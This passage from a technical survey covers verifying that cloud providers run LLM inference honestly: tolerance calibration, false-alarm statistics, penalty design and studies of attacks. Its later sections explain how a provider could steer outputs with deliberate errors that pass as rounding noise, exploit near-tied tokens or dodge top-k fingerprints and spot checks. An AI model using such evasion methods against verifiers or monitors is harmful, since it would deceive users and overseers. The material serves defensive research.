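*R* is zero if every *yᵢ* equals exp(*sᵢ*). Suppose a row has two scores, 1 and 2, and the secret numbers are 3 and 5. The correct exponentials give *R* = log(*e*³ × *e*¹⁰) − 13 = 0. If the GPU returns a first value that is 1% too high, *R* becomes 3 × log 1.01, or about 0.03. The GPU could cancel this by lowering the second value by about 0.6%, but calculating that amount requires the ratio of the secret numbers, 3 to 5.

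The CPU doesn't need the individual scores either. Each score is a dot product of a query vector with a key vector, so the CPU can sum the keys with weights *aᵢ* and take a single dot product with the query per row. It computes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that a wrong row passes. If the GPU changes at least two values, its changes cancel exactly for at most one possible value of any given *aᵢ*, so the chance that they cancel is at most 1/*N*. The CPU then multiplies *R* by a random number from the normal distribution and compares the result with the tolerance ε′. If the changes don't cancel and leave an error of size σ′, the error passes with a probability of at most 2Φ(ε′/σ′) − 1. Repeating both parts of the check with new random numbers lowers the overall chance of passing a wrong row.

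The proof has a gap, though. It treats any row whose *R* is within the tolerance as rounding error, even if the GPU made large changes that nearly cancelled. When the individual changes are small, several values of *aᵢ* can bring *R* close enough to zero, so the true chance can be higher than 1/*N*. The random multiplier also seems unnecessary, because *R* is already a single number and comparing it directly with a tolerance would never miss an error above that tolerance.

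Chen and colleagues set the tolerances at twice the largest difference in honest 16-bit runs. The table gives the time for each check on Qwen3-14B, with ten repetitions, and the time the CPU would need to recompute the same step. Prefill used a 6,000-token prompt, and decoding used a 10,000-token cache.

| Phase | Step | Check | Recomputation | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | Exponentials | 0.12 s | 2.34 s | 19.5× |
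| Prefill | Product with values | 0.036 s | 0.41 s | 11.4× |
| Decoding | Exponentials | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms | 16.3× |
| Decoding | Product with values | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms | 13.8× |

With 6,000-token prompts, the whole system produced its first token 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running everything on the protected CPU, and 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the earlier division of work. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary GPU without verification, which would surely be faster. One reason is that this system's GPU has to send the full matrix of exponentials to the CPU, while the fastest attention kernels never store that matrix.

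In each of the four settings, the checks caught all 1,000 deliberate errors and rejected none of the 1,000 honest runs. But the errors were large. Chen and colleagues changed each affected number by 1% of its size or by 0.01, whichever was greater, so a value of 0.001 changed by ten times its own size. The tests therefore don't measure how well the checks catch errors just above the tolerance.

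## How the tolerance is set

Most of the tolerances described so far come from rules of thumb. Chen and colleagues doubled the largest difference they saw in honest runs of their attention check, Yao and colleagues tripled the largest difference they saw for TAO's operators, and Ong and colleagues set TOPLOC's thresholds somewhat above the worst honest results in their tables. These rules may work well, but a verifier can't learn from them how often an honest provider will fail. That requires treating the threshold as part of a statistical test and estimating the test's error rates from data.

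### From honest runs to a threshold

Karvonen and colleagues start from a specification that fixes the model's weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed this specification. Calibration then takes four steps:

1. Run the model to the specification on trusted hardware, replay the outputs and record the differences.
2. Choose a statistic that turns the differences into one number, such as the average token score over 1,000 tokens.
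3. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of honest batches, say 1%, exceeds it.
4. Run deliberate deviations, such as a quantized cache, and count how many stay below the threshold.

The verifier needs new data from honest runs to measure the false alarm rate, because a threshold fitted to one set of runs will usually do better on those runs than on new ones. The threshold also depends on how many token scores are averaged in each batch. If the scores are independent, an average over 100 tokens has about three times the standard deviation of an average over 1,000.

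Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch at random from all the tokens of a configuration. In practice, a batch is usually one or more whole answers, and mismatches may cluster in some answers. A threshold calibrated on shuffled tokens could then cause more false alarms than intended. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each answer as a single observation, so they don't have to assume its tokens are independent.

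The choice of statistic matters as much as the threshold. For example, clipping large token scores can greatly reduce the data a verifier needs to detect a deviation. Suppose one honest token in 1,000 scores 4 and the rest score 0. A batch of 1,000 tokens has five or more of these outliers about 0.4% of the time, so a verifier aiming for a false alarm rate below 1% could reject averages above 0.016, the value for four outliers. A deviation that adds ten scores of 0.5 raises the average by 0.005 and would usually pass. If the verifier clips every score at 0.5, the threshold for four outliers falls to 0.002, and the same deviation exceeds it.

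### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction gives a simple way to choose the threshold without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. As *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) sets out, the rule sorts *m* calibration scores and uses the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, with

*k* = ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

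where α is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 honest scores and a target of 1%, *k* is 990. If a new honest score comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. In general, the false alarm rate is at most α. It is also at least α − 1/(*m* + 1) if there are no ties, by the standard result that *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) quotes, so the threshold isn't needlessly loose.

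The rule shows how much data a target requires. With 50 scores and a target of 1%, *k* would be 51, so no finite threshold guarantees the target. The target needs at least 99 scores, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score. Yao and colleagues calibrated TAO on 50 inputs. For a single error measurement, using the largest of 50 values as the threshold guarantees a false alarm rate of at most about 2%, but TAO compares many measurements at once, so its overall rate could be higher. The threefold margin presumably lowers the rate a great deal, but the calibration data can't show by how much.

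The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn. If the verifier sets the tolerance at the largest of 99 scores, there is a 37% chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 scores.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) tested conformal thresholds on three language-model classifiers with a target false alarm rate of 1%. On data like the calibration data, the rates were 0.1 to 0.8%, compared with 0.8 to 4.0% for uncalibrated thresholds. But the classifier with the lowest rate caught only 56% of true cases, down from 89%, probably because its scores took only a few distinct values and the threshold had to be set where the false alarm rate was well below the target. Counting mismatched tokens in short answers could cause the same problem. The conformal guarantee also didn't extend to data from arbitrary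 other sources. For a verifier, new prompts, GPUs or software could break it in the same way.

In a companion paper, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues equalize the false alarm rate across groups of tokens with different entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the candidate tokens. With a single threshold, most false alarms could occur at positions where many tokens are plausible.

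### What zero false alarms prove

Suppose a check raises no false alarms in 1,000 independent honest runs. If the true false-alarm rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.3%, so the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* clean runs, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that checks 100,000 honest answers a day would make about 300 false accusations.

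The Clopper–Pearson limit extends this to any number of false alarms. It is the false-alarm rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. One false alarm in 1,000 runs gives an upper limit of about 0.47%.

The runs have to be independent. For each pairing of GPUs, Ong and colleagues tested 400 prompts on each of three models and took 17 fingerprints per prompt. This produced 20,400 fingerprints from only 1,200 answers. Treating the fingerprints as independent would give an upper limit on the error rate of 0.015% per fingerprint. If errors cluster within answers, the number of answers matters more, and 1,200 answers only support a limit of about 0.25% per answer.

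A bigger problem with TOPLOC's perfect record is that Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the same error tables they used to report zero false alarms. Any threshold above the largest error from honest inference in a table will produce no false alarms in that table. The low number of penalties in Prime Intellect's later production run is better evidence, because those data came after the thresholds were set.

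### One threshold for every model

A global threshold has to accept honest output from the noisiest model, so it is looser than necessary for the others. The table shows the worst results from honest runs, in which Ong and colleagues generated and checked text with the same model. TOPLOC's thresholds are 38 mismatched exponents and a mean mantissa difference of 10.

| Model | Most exponent mismatches | Largest mean mantissa difference |
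| --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 8 | 2.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 4.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17 | 2.39 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 19 | 5.38 |

For INTELLECT-1, the thresholds are roughly four to five times the worst honest values. A provider serving INTELLECT-1 could introduce much larger errors than one serving Gemma before any value exceeded the range its own model normally produces.

The tolerance also has to account for differences between answers. In a test with 2,000 queries, Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grew moderately with token position, because later tokens depend on more cached values that contain errors. Thresholds based on answers of 512 tokens may therefore be too strict for much longer ones. Ong and colleagues suggest that telling fp8 from bf16 may require a separate threshold for each answer, which the verifier would predict from how unstable its own computation is.

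Fitting thresholds to each model and deployment requires more calibration but allows a tighter check. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recommend it because mismatch rates in honest runs differed by a factor of four between their models. They treat the noise as a joint property of the model and its serving software. The two mixture-of-experts models were the noisiest, possibly because small errors can change which experts process a token and so lead to larger errors. But four models aren't enough to separate the effects of this design from those of the software.

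### Which configurations count as honest

Calibration needs a list of honest configurations, which data alone can't supply. TAO accepts any optimization that changes only the order or grouping of the arithmetic. It doesn't accept quantization or approximate versions of mathematical functions unless the model's owner declares them and calibrates for them separately. Yao and colleagues suggest handling new hardware or software by adding it to a list of permitted families and updating the thresholds.

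This criterion is less objective than it sounds, because some permitted changes have larger effects than forbidden ones. The table shows the 99.9th percentile of the Token-DiFR scores that Karvonen and colleagues measured, excluding infinite scores. The verifier always ran vLLM on one H200.

| Provider's configuration | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One H200 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
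| Four H200s | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Four A100s | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| One A100 | 0.12 | 4.02 |
| One H200 with HuggingFace software | 0.12 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 (deviation) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| fp8 KV cache (deviation) | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights (deviation) | 2.69 | 3.07 |

For Llama, every honest configuration scores well below every deviation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest provider that runs on one A100 or uses HuggingFace software has larger extreme scores than a provider that uses 4-bit weights. It isn't clear whether the model's mixture-of-experts design or the serving software is responsible.

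Karvonen and colleagues point out that the user has to decide which differences are acceptable. They left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest group but kept the runs on one A100. The 99.9th percentile score for those runs is more than twice that of the fp8 cache, though both average about 0.02. A customer may well accept any type of GPU and still object to a quantized cache, but that preference doesn't follow from the size of the errors. The verifier could still distinguish the A100 runs from the fp8 cache with enough tokens, probably because clipping reduced the weight of the A100's extreme scores and the fp8 cache caused more mismatches overall.

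The choice of honest group determined what the check could detect on this model:

- With only the matching H200 runs in the group, a few thousand tokens revealed even the small temperature change.
- With all the vLLM runs, the check missed the temperature change but still detected the fp8 cache.
- With the HuggingFace runs added, the fp8 cache also became hard to detect.

It detected 4-bit weights and a wrong seed with all three groups.

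Pooling also hides differences in how often honest providers fail. Suppose four configurations contribute equally to the honest group and all the highest scores come from one of them. A threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate for the whole group then gives 4% for that configuration and zero for the other three. The verifier can instead calculate a 1% threshold for each configuration and use the highest, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1% for every configuration but lets more deviations pass.

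Matched calibration avoids this trade-off by comparing each provider only with honest runs on the same hardware and software. The verifier then needs to know which hardware and software the provider uses. It also needs a way to check this, because a provider could get a looser threshold by falsely claiming to use a noisier configuration.

### Choosing the tolerance by a deliberate change

For practical use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler approach. The verifier runs a single reference configuration, then changes it, for instance by quantizing the cache to fp8 or raising the temperature to 1.1. It uses the resulting scores to set the tolerance and flags only providers that deviate more. This way, it doesn't have to test every kind of hardware a provider might use.

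This makes the threshold a standard of acceptable quality. A customer who wouldn't mind an fp8 cache doesn't need to know whether a difference came from quantization or from an unusual GPU. However, every provider can now quantize its cache without being flagged. The method also may not protect all honest providers. In the table, one A100 running Qwen3-30B-A3B produces larger extreme scores than either of the suggested changes, so a threshold based on those scores could still reject it.

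Amazon's cloud company, AWS, uses a related idea to test whether its AI chips run models correctly. Its *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* feeds the same reference tokens to the reference model and the model being tested, as a replay does. By default, the relative error must stay under 1.1% for the top 5 logits, 2% for the top 50, 3% for the top 1,000 and 5% for all logits. The 1.1% limit is about one and a half to three bf16 steps.

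A chip can exceed these limits simply because bf16 is imprecise. AWS therefore also runs the model on an ordinary processor in both FP32 and bf16. The difference between those two runs shows how much error bf16 causes by itself, and AWS compares it with the difference between the chip's bf16 results and FP32. The chip passes if it meets any one of three conditions:

- All prompts stay within the fixed limits.
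- The chip's errors have no more spread than the ordinary bf16 errors.
- The two error distributions score at least 0.99 on a similarity measure called BC, presumably the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions.

Requiring only one of the three conditions reduces false alarms, which suits engineers looking for bugs in their own product. It would be riskier against a dishonest provider, who would only have to satisfy the easiest condition. If each condition independently let 5% of deviations pass, about 14% would pass overall.

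### Checking the same provider repeatedly

A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate is meant for a single check. If the verifier applies it to 300 independent batches from an honest provider, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues saw this when they tested an earlier rule that raises an alarm at the first highly suspicious token. The rule flagged 98 to 100% of their honest streams, each 250 answers long.

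Their own test stays valid however often the verifier looks at the result. After each answer, it multiplies the running evidence value by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here, *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper limit on how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how much each answer changes the evidence. The earlier example with multipliers of 5.75 and 0.75 used *q* = 0.05 and λ = 5. If the verifier chooses λ before seeing the answer and keeps the multiplier positive, the average multiplier for an honest provider is at most 1. The method uses previous answers to estimate *r*, the rate at which the provider's answers contain a suspicious mismatch. It then sets λ to (*r* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which makes the evidence grow fastest if the estimate is correct. It sets λ to zero when *r* is below *q*, and caps λ so that no single answer can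 reduce the evidence by more than half.

The value of *q* comes from the Clopper–Pearson limit. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest answers and seven definitions of a suspicious mismatch, and allowed a total chance of 0.5% that any of the seven limits was too low. As a result, even a type of mismatch that never occurred in calibration gets a limit of 5.6%. When the limits are correct, the chance of a false alarm is 0.5%, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over an unlimited period.

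Suppose the limit is 5% and a deviating provider triggers the event in 20% of answers. With the best λ, the evidence reaches the alarm level of 200 after about 38 answers. If the provider triggers the event in 6% of answers, this takes over 5,000 answers. If the provider stays at or below 5%, the evidence doesn't tend to grow, so checking more answers doesn't help detect the deviation.

Running several tests also increases false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues recommend monitoring a few statistics in parallel because each is good at detecting different faults. Five tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each could flag up to 5% of honest batches, so the verifier has to set a lower rate for each test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead average the evidence from their seven definitions. The average is always at least a seventh of the largest value, so they lose little evidence and don't have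 to pick the best definition in advance.

### Prompts that make honest providers fail

Conformal thresholds and continuous monitoring both depend on future prompts resembling the calibration prompts. But customers choose the prompts, and some might benefit from a false alarm, for example by getting a refund. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could search for prompts that cause large numbers to cancel early in the computation. The small numbers left over would have large relative errors, which could spread through a long answer. They raise this attack as a concern for TOPLOC and similar methods but didn't test it.

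A low average false alarm rate offers little protection. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes an honest provider fail verification half the time. These prompts add only 0.05 percentage points to the average, but a customer who sends only such prompts would see a false alarm rate of 50%.

Setting a separate threshold for each answer, as Ong and colleagues suggested for fp8, might also help here. The verifier could replay a suspicious answer in two honest configurations and allow a larger difference if the two disagree strongly. But a dishonest provider would then have more room to deviate on those prompts. Alternatively, the verifier could draw no conclusions from unstable answers. It could also choose its own test prompts, but it would have to make sure the provider couldn't recognize them.

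### From error rates to penalties

A verifier that checks only some jobs can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In TAO, the provider puts down a deposit and loses an amount *S* if the system finds it guilty. Suppose honest work costs *C* per job and cheap cheating, such as using a smaller model, costs *C*′. The checks cover a fraction φ of jobs, have a miss rate of ε₁ and have a false alarm rate of ε₂. With a payment of *R* per job, Yao and colleagues give the expected profits as

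- honest: *R* − *C* − ε₂*S*
- cheating: *R* − *C*′ − φ(1 − ε₁)*S*

Honesty pays better if

*S* > (*C* − *C*′) / (φ(1 − ε₁) − ε₂).

Suppose an honest job costs the provider 1 and cheating saves 0.5. If the verifier checks 5% of jobs with a miss rate of 0.1% and no false alarms, the penalty has to exceed 0.5/0.04995, or about 10. If false alarms affect 1% of all honest jobs, it has to exceed about 12.5. An honest provider would then lose an average of 0.125 per job to false alarms, an eighth of its costs, and would have to charge more to make up for it. If false alarms affected 5% of all honest jobs, no penalty would be large enough, because honest providers would lose as much in penalties as cheaters.

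This formula applies the false alarm rate to every job, including those that nobody checks. If false alarms occur only during checks, an honest provider loses φε₂*S* per job and the condition becomes

*S* > (*C* − *C*′) / (φ(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)).

The penalty in the example then only has to exceed about 10.1, even with a false alarm rate of 1% per check.

The miss rate depends heavily on the type of deviation. A rate of 0.1% might be realistic for a completely different model, but mild quantization could pass most checks. If 90% of deviating jobs pass and the saving is still 0.5, the corrected condition requires a penalty of about 111. A smaller saving would reduce the required penalty proportionally.

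In TAO, φ includes random audits, which users fund through fees, and voluntary challenges by outsiders. A challenger receives part of the penalty if the challenge succeeds and loses its deposit if it fails, which should discourage pointless challenges. But the formula for challenging an honest provider leaves out the reward the challenger would receive if the check raised a false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 12.5, the challenger's share is half of it, a challenge costs 1 and the challenger's deposit is 5. A customer who found a prompt on which honest providers fail 60% of the time would gain an average of 0.6 × 6.25 − 1 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.75 per challenge.

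## Manipulation small enough to pass as rounding error

A provider that quantizes a model to save money accepts whatever errors result, but a provider could also choose its errors to manipulate the output. For example, to make an answer recommend a certain product, it could run the promised model in full but slightly alter the intermediate values, keeping each change small enough to pass as rounding error. Whether this works depends on how far many small changes can move the output when they are all chosen to move it in the same direction.

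Researchers have already exploited a similar tolerance in a scheme for verifying training. In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, a company saves intermediate versions of a model as evidence that it trained the model. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps and accepts small differences in the results. Researchers later forged records that passed this check, using less computation than honest training would have needed.

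### Why deliberate errors go further

A logit is a sum of several thousand products of hidden-state values and weights. Suppose there are 4,096 products, every weight has a size of 0.02, and the tolerance lets each hidden-state value be off by 0.001. Each product can then be off by 0.00002. If errors of that size have random signs, most of them cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.0013, or 64 times the error in one product. If errors of the same size all push the logit upward, it changes by about 0.08, or 4,096 times the error in one product.

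Most of the checks described so far would treat honest and deliberate differences of the same size alike, because they ignore the pattern of the differences. Measurements of honest runs are also weak evidence of what a dishonest provider could achieve, since deliberate differences wouldn't mostly cancel as honest ones do. This weakens Yao and colleagues' argument that there is little room for attack because the differences between honest GPUs don't grow steadily from the first operator to the last.

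### Attacks on TAO

TAO checks operators one at a time, so a provider would have to keep the output of every operator within that operator's tolerance. A TAO dispute ends with a single operator whose inputs both sides accept. If every operator is within its tolerance, the provider would presumably win the dispute, even though a verifier that reran the whole model might notice that the final logits were wrong.

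Yao and colleagues therefore tested whether changes of this kind can alter the model's choice. Their simulated attacker knows the model, the input, all the thresholds and the dispute rules. It can change the output of any operator, but not the model's weights or structure, because the model's owner has published commitments to both. It succeeds if the model chooses a particular wrong answer (a token for Qwen3-8B, a class for BERT-large and ResNet-152).

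For each input, they ranked the wrong answers by how far their logits fell below the winner's, divided them into five equal bands, and drew one target at random from each band. They then used a standard optimization method to search for changes that would make the target win. The table shows the range of success rates across the five bands.

| Limit on each operator's output | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
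| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The worst-case bound assumes that rounding errors all push the same way, so it leaves the most room for deliberate errors that do. BERT-large was more exposed than Qwen3-8B under this bound, perhaps because its targets were closer. In the nearest band, they started about 9 logits behind the top-scoring output, compared with about 19 for Qwen3-8B. Under the probabilistic bound, the highest success rate on Qwen3-8B corresponds to 12 of 500 attempts. Halving that bound reduced the success rate to below 1% in every band.

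The measured thresholds stopped every attempt. With only 250 attempts per band, the true success rate in any one band could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for false alarms. A better search might also succeed.

### Near ties between tokens

Choosing targets at random made the attacker's task much harder than it would usually be. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so even the nearest band contains about 30,000 of them, and a random draw will almost never pick the runner-up. In the tests of the measured thresholds, targets in that band started about 18 logits behind the winner, which makes them tens of millions of times less probable. A provider that wanted to steer an answer would rarely need such an unlikely token, because it could wait for a position where two tokens had similar probabilities.

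The failed attempts give some idea of what might happen there. The next table shows their average reduction of the gap between the winner and the target in the nearest band, both as an amount and as a percentage of the original gap.

| Limit on each operator's output | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured errors × 1 | 0.02 (0.3%) | 0.31 (4.0%) | 0.77 (4.2%) |
| Measured errors × 3 | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.94 (12%) | 2.05 (11%) |
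| Probabilistic bound | 0.71 (8.9%) | 0.50 (6.7%) | 7.31 (40%) |
| Worst-case bound | 8.34 (94%) | 2.67 (34%) | 18.9 (98%) |

Yao and colleagues use the same symbol for TAO's threefold safety margin and the scale factor in their attack results, so the second row most likely describes the deployed thresholds, although they don't confirm this. If it does, the relevant figure for Qwen3-8B is 2.05 logits, not 0.77.

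A shift of either size would be enough to reverse many close decisions. If the most likely token has a probability of 60% and the second has 30%, their logits are 0.69 apart, and at 80% and 12% they are 1.9 apart. Such gaps are probably common, since the median gap between the top two tokens was 3.0 in the test of greedy speculative decoding described earlier. A provider could therefore probably change some tokens while keeping every operator within TAO's measured thresholds.

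The tests don't settle this inference. The shifts are averages for distant targets, and the runner-up could be harder to promote. Tokens that compete for the same position often have similar meanings and output weights, so a change that raises one logit tends to raise the other. But the search stopped once progress became very slow, and a stronger method might have moved the logits further. A direct test would target the runner-up and report the success rate for different gaps.

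The fixed rule Yao and colleagues suggest for near-ties probably wouldn't solve the problem, because a provider that can shift the gap by a whole logit can move it across any threshold for applying the rule.

Surprisingly, the table shows that for ResNet-152, a limit of three times the measured errors gave the attacker more room than the probabilistic bound did, allowing a shift of 0.94 rather than 0.50. TAO's committee is supposed to apply the stricter limit, but for this model its limit seems to be looser overall.

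Yao and colleagues also argue that a targeted attack would be unprofitable, because they assume it costs the provider far more than the job pays. But the only income in their formula is the payment for the job. They mention manipulated advertising as a reason for verification, and an advertiser could pay much more for a changed recommendation than a customer pays for an answer.

### Replaying blocks of layers in trusted hardware

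All of TAO's attack tests used FP32, so they don't show what happens in bf16, where rounding errors are much larger. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, compared several number formats. Their system, AFTune, is meant for customers who aren't allowed to see the model's weights. It covers both fine-tuning and inference, and checks an answer as follows:

1. The provider divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers, saves the hidden states at the boundaries between blocks, and sends the customer a hash of each.
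2. After the answer is finished, the customer picks a block to check.
3. A trusted execution environment on the provider's premises loads the weights of that block and its saved input, and compares their hashes with the commitments.
4. It recomputes the block's output *ŷ* and accepts the saved output *y* if ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ is at most τ.

With Llama-3.1-8B split into blocks of four layers, saving the hidden states slowed inference by 4% and took 0.84 megabytes per request. A check took 12.5 seconds. The weights are identical for both parties, so an exact hash protects them and only the hidden states need a tolerance.

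Jin and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the design of the system and can change the hidden states at every boundary. They searched for the smallest changes that would alter the model's prediction, either to a chosen answer or to any other answer. They then compared the size of those changes with the differences between honest computations, rather than fixing a threshold and counting successes. They tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models.

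In bf16, the changes needed to manipulate a result were often within or near the range of differences between honest runs. A threshold loose enough to accept honest results would also accept many manipulated ones. In FP32, the differences between honest runs were three to four orders of magnitude smaller than in bf16 and well below the smallest change that worked in any test. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least FP32 for checking inference.

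The bf16 result may be somewhat pessimistic for other schemes. AFTune's provider uses a GPU and its trusted environment runs on a CPU, so some of the difference between honest results comes from the mismatch in hardware. A verifier with the same type of GPU as the provider would probably see smaller differences and could set a tighter threshold.

The FP32 result can't hold for every input, because the smallest change that alters a prediction depends on how close the top two candidates are. When they are almost exactly tied, rounding error alone can change the winner, so a change that small is enough for an attacker. The result shows that FP32 leaves a wide safety margin for the tested inputs, but that margin doesn't extend to near ties.

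There is also some tension with the results for TAO, where changes about as large as the measured FP32 errors moved Qwen3-8B's logits by 0.77. This is probably because the attacker could act in more places. TAO gives each of a model's thousands of operators its own tolerance, while AFTune sets one for each block, and a 32-layer model has only eight blocks of four layers. Longer blocks accumulate more rounding error and so need a higher threshold, but they leave the attacker fewer separate tolerances to combine. Replaying the whole model leaves the fewest, because it compares only the final result.

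Jin and colleagues found that the attacks needed the smallest changes in the last layers, which have the shortest path to the output, and usually the largest changes in the early layers.

Spot checks complicate the attacker's choice between concentrating a change and spreading it out. If the customer checks one of eight blocks at random, a provider that alters the output of a single block has a seven in eight chance of escaping the check, but it has to put the whole change in that block. Spreading the change over all eight makes each part smaller, but the customer is certain to check an altered block. In FP32, the safety margin should make even these smaller changes detectable, but in bf16 they could all go unnoticed.

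Jin and colleagues add that such an attack is hard to carry out while serving customers. The provider has to solve an optimization problem for each request, which takes many passes through the model, but the customer expects an answer within seconds. They call this a practical mitigation, not a security guarantee. The time limit offers less protection for overnight jobs or questions the provider can predict.

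Changes to the weights during fine-tuning were much harder to hide than changes to hidden states. Even in bf16, the smallest effective weight changes were orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest computations. Each search looked for a change that had to affect only one example, and an attack on many examples would need still larger changes. One reason weight changes are harder to hide may be that a training step adds only a small update to the existing weights. Rounding errors in the update are tiny compared with the weights, so the tolerance can be tight.

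### Changes that barely affect a top-*k* fingerprint

Some attacks exploit what a check doesn't measure rather than how wide its tolerance is. TOPLOC compares only the 128 largest values in the final hidden states of 32 tokens, so a provider could try to change the answer while leaving those values nearly intact.

Baser and colleagues give a condition under which this kind of fingerprint barely changes. If no value in the final hidden state moves by more than ε, and the smallest selected value exceeds the largest unselected value by more than 2ε, the fingerprint keeps the same positions and each recorded value changes by at most ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the two values at the cut-off are 12.0 and 11.7, they can move at worst to 11.9 and 11.8, which keeps them in the same order. In a list of 131,072 numbers, the values at the cut-off will often be too close together to meet this condition,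 but TOPLOC tolerates up to 38 mismatches.

Baser and colleagues simulate an attacker who can see the hidden states and can change the prompt, the weights or the hidden states, but can't break the cryptography. The attacker looks for changes that stay small in the final layer but still change the answer. They ran 100 attacks with ten random seeds each, and compared TOPLOC with their own scheme, TensorCommitments. Both schemes detected nearly all of the altered system prompts from TOPLOC's original tests. On the new attacks, they report that TensorCommitments improved detection by 12% for noise added to the model and by 48% for altered prompts.

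They also tested three ways of cutting costs that weren't designed to preserve the fingerprint. One replaces weight matrices with low-rank approximations, which need less arithmetic. The table gives the share of cases each scheme detected.

| Deviation | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipping layers | 97% | 99% |
| Low-rank weights | 73% | 92% |
| 4-bit computation reported as 16-bit | 62% | 90% |

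TOPLOC did worst when the provider approximated a layer instead of leaving it out. Thresholds fitted to the model might close part of the gap, as they did in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The table gives detection rates without false alarm rates, so it isn't clear how often each scheme wrongly flagged honest providers.

The result for altered prompts is harder to interpret. The attack is designed to keep the final hidden states close to those of the original answer, but a TOPLOC verifier replays the answer it received and does not have the original. If the experiment used the original answer as its reference, the 48% may not hold in real use.

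TensorCommitments takes advantage of the fact that a change can be small in the final layer and large in the layer where it started. The provider commits to the hidden states of every layer before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The verifier then recomputes individual numbers in the selected layers from their committed inputs, and accepts differences up to a tolerance. Suppose it selects an altered layer with probability *p* and checks *k* random numbers there, and a fraction ρ of the numbers in that layer are outside the tolerance. It detects the change with a probability of at least

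*p*(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.5, ρ = 1% and *k* = 100, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 32%. If the provider keeps every number within the tolerance, ρ and the guaranteed chance are both zero. Baser and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Like TAO, their scheme gives the provider a separate allowance at each step.

How the verifier selects layers also affects what an informed attacker can do. Baser and colleagues normally select the layers with the most influence on the output. An attacker that knew this rule and changed only the other layers was never detected, but just 4.0% of its attacks altered the output. When the verifier selected layers at random, the attacker targeted the influential ones. The verifier missed only 19.8% of these attacks, but 10.6% of all attacks both escaped detection and altered the output. Mixing the two rules gives every layer some chance of selection,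 provided that the verifier has the resources to check each one.

### How much freedom the choice of tokens leaves

A provider can exploit a near tie by outputting the other token, without altering any hidden states. Even with a shared seed, a token that narrowly lost in the replay gets a Token-DiFR score that rounding could explain.

The number of free choices limits how much a provider can influence a text in this way. A position with two acceptable tokens gives the provider one bit of choice. If a share *p* of positions has two acceptable tokens and the others have one, the provider controls at most *p* bits per token. Suppose 5% of the positions in a 300-token answer are near ties. The provider then has 15 free choices, or 0.05 bits per token, and can select any of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 texts. This is a simplification because each choice changes the rest of the text, including where later near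 ties occur.

A limit on the average score, or on the number of mismatches, reduces this freedom because the provider can't take the losing token every time. If the verifier accepts at most three mismatches in the 300 tokens, the provider can use none, one, two or three of its 15 opportunities. That leaves

1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576

texts, or about 9.2 bits instead of 15. Honest rounding errors may also use up some of the allowed mismatches, which would reduce the number further. Without a shared seed, the provider has far more freedom, since it can choose any token that the model might plausibly have sampled.

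Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured this leeway in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and put it at less than 0.5% of the information that answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B could otherwise carry.

Even a few bits can matter to the customer. Most near ties are between words that barely affect the meaning, but one could decide between "yes" and "no" or between two products. A single decisive change is also hard to detect from the average score. If a provider replaces one token in a batch of 1,000 with one that scores 3, the average rises by only 0.003, compared with an honest average of about 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B. Clipping the scores makes the increase even smaller. The verifier could check the highest score separately, but honest tokens occasionally score that high too.

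## What a match within tolerance does not show

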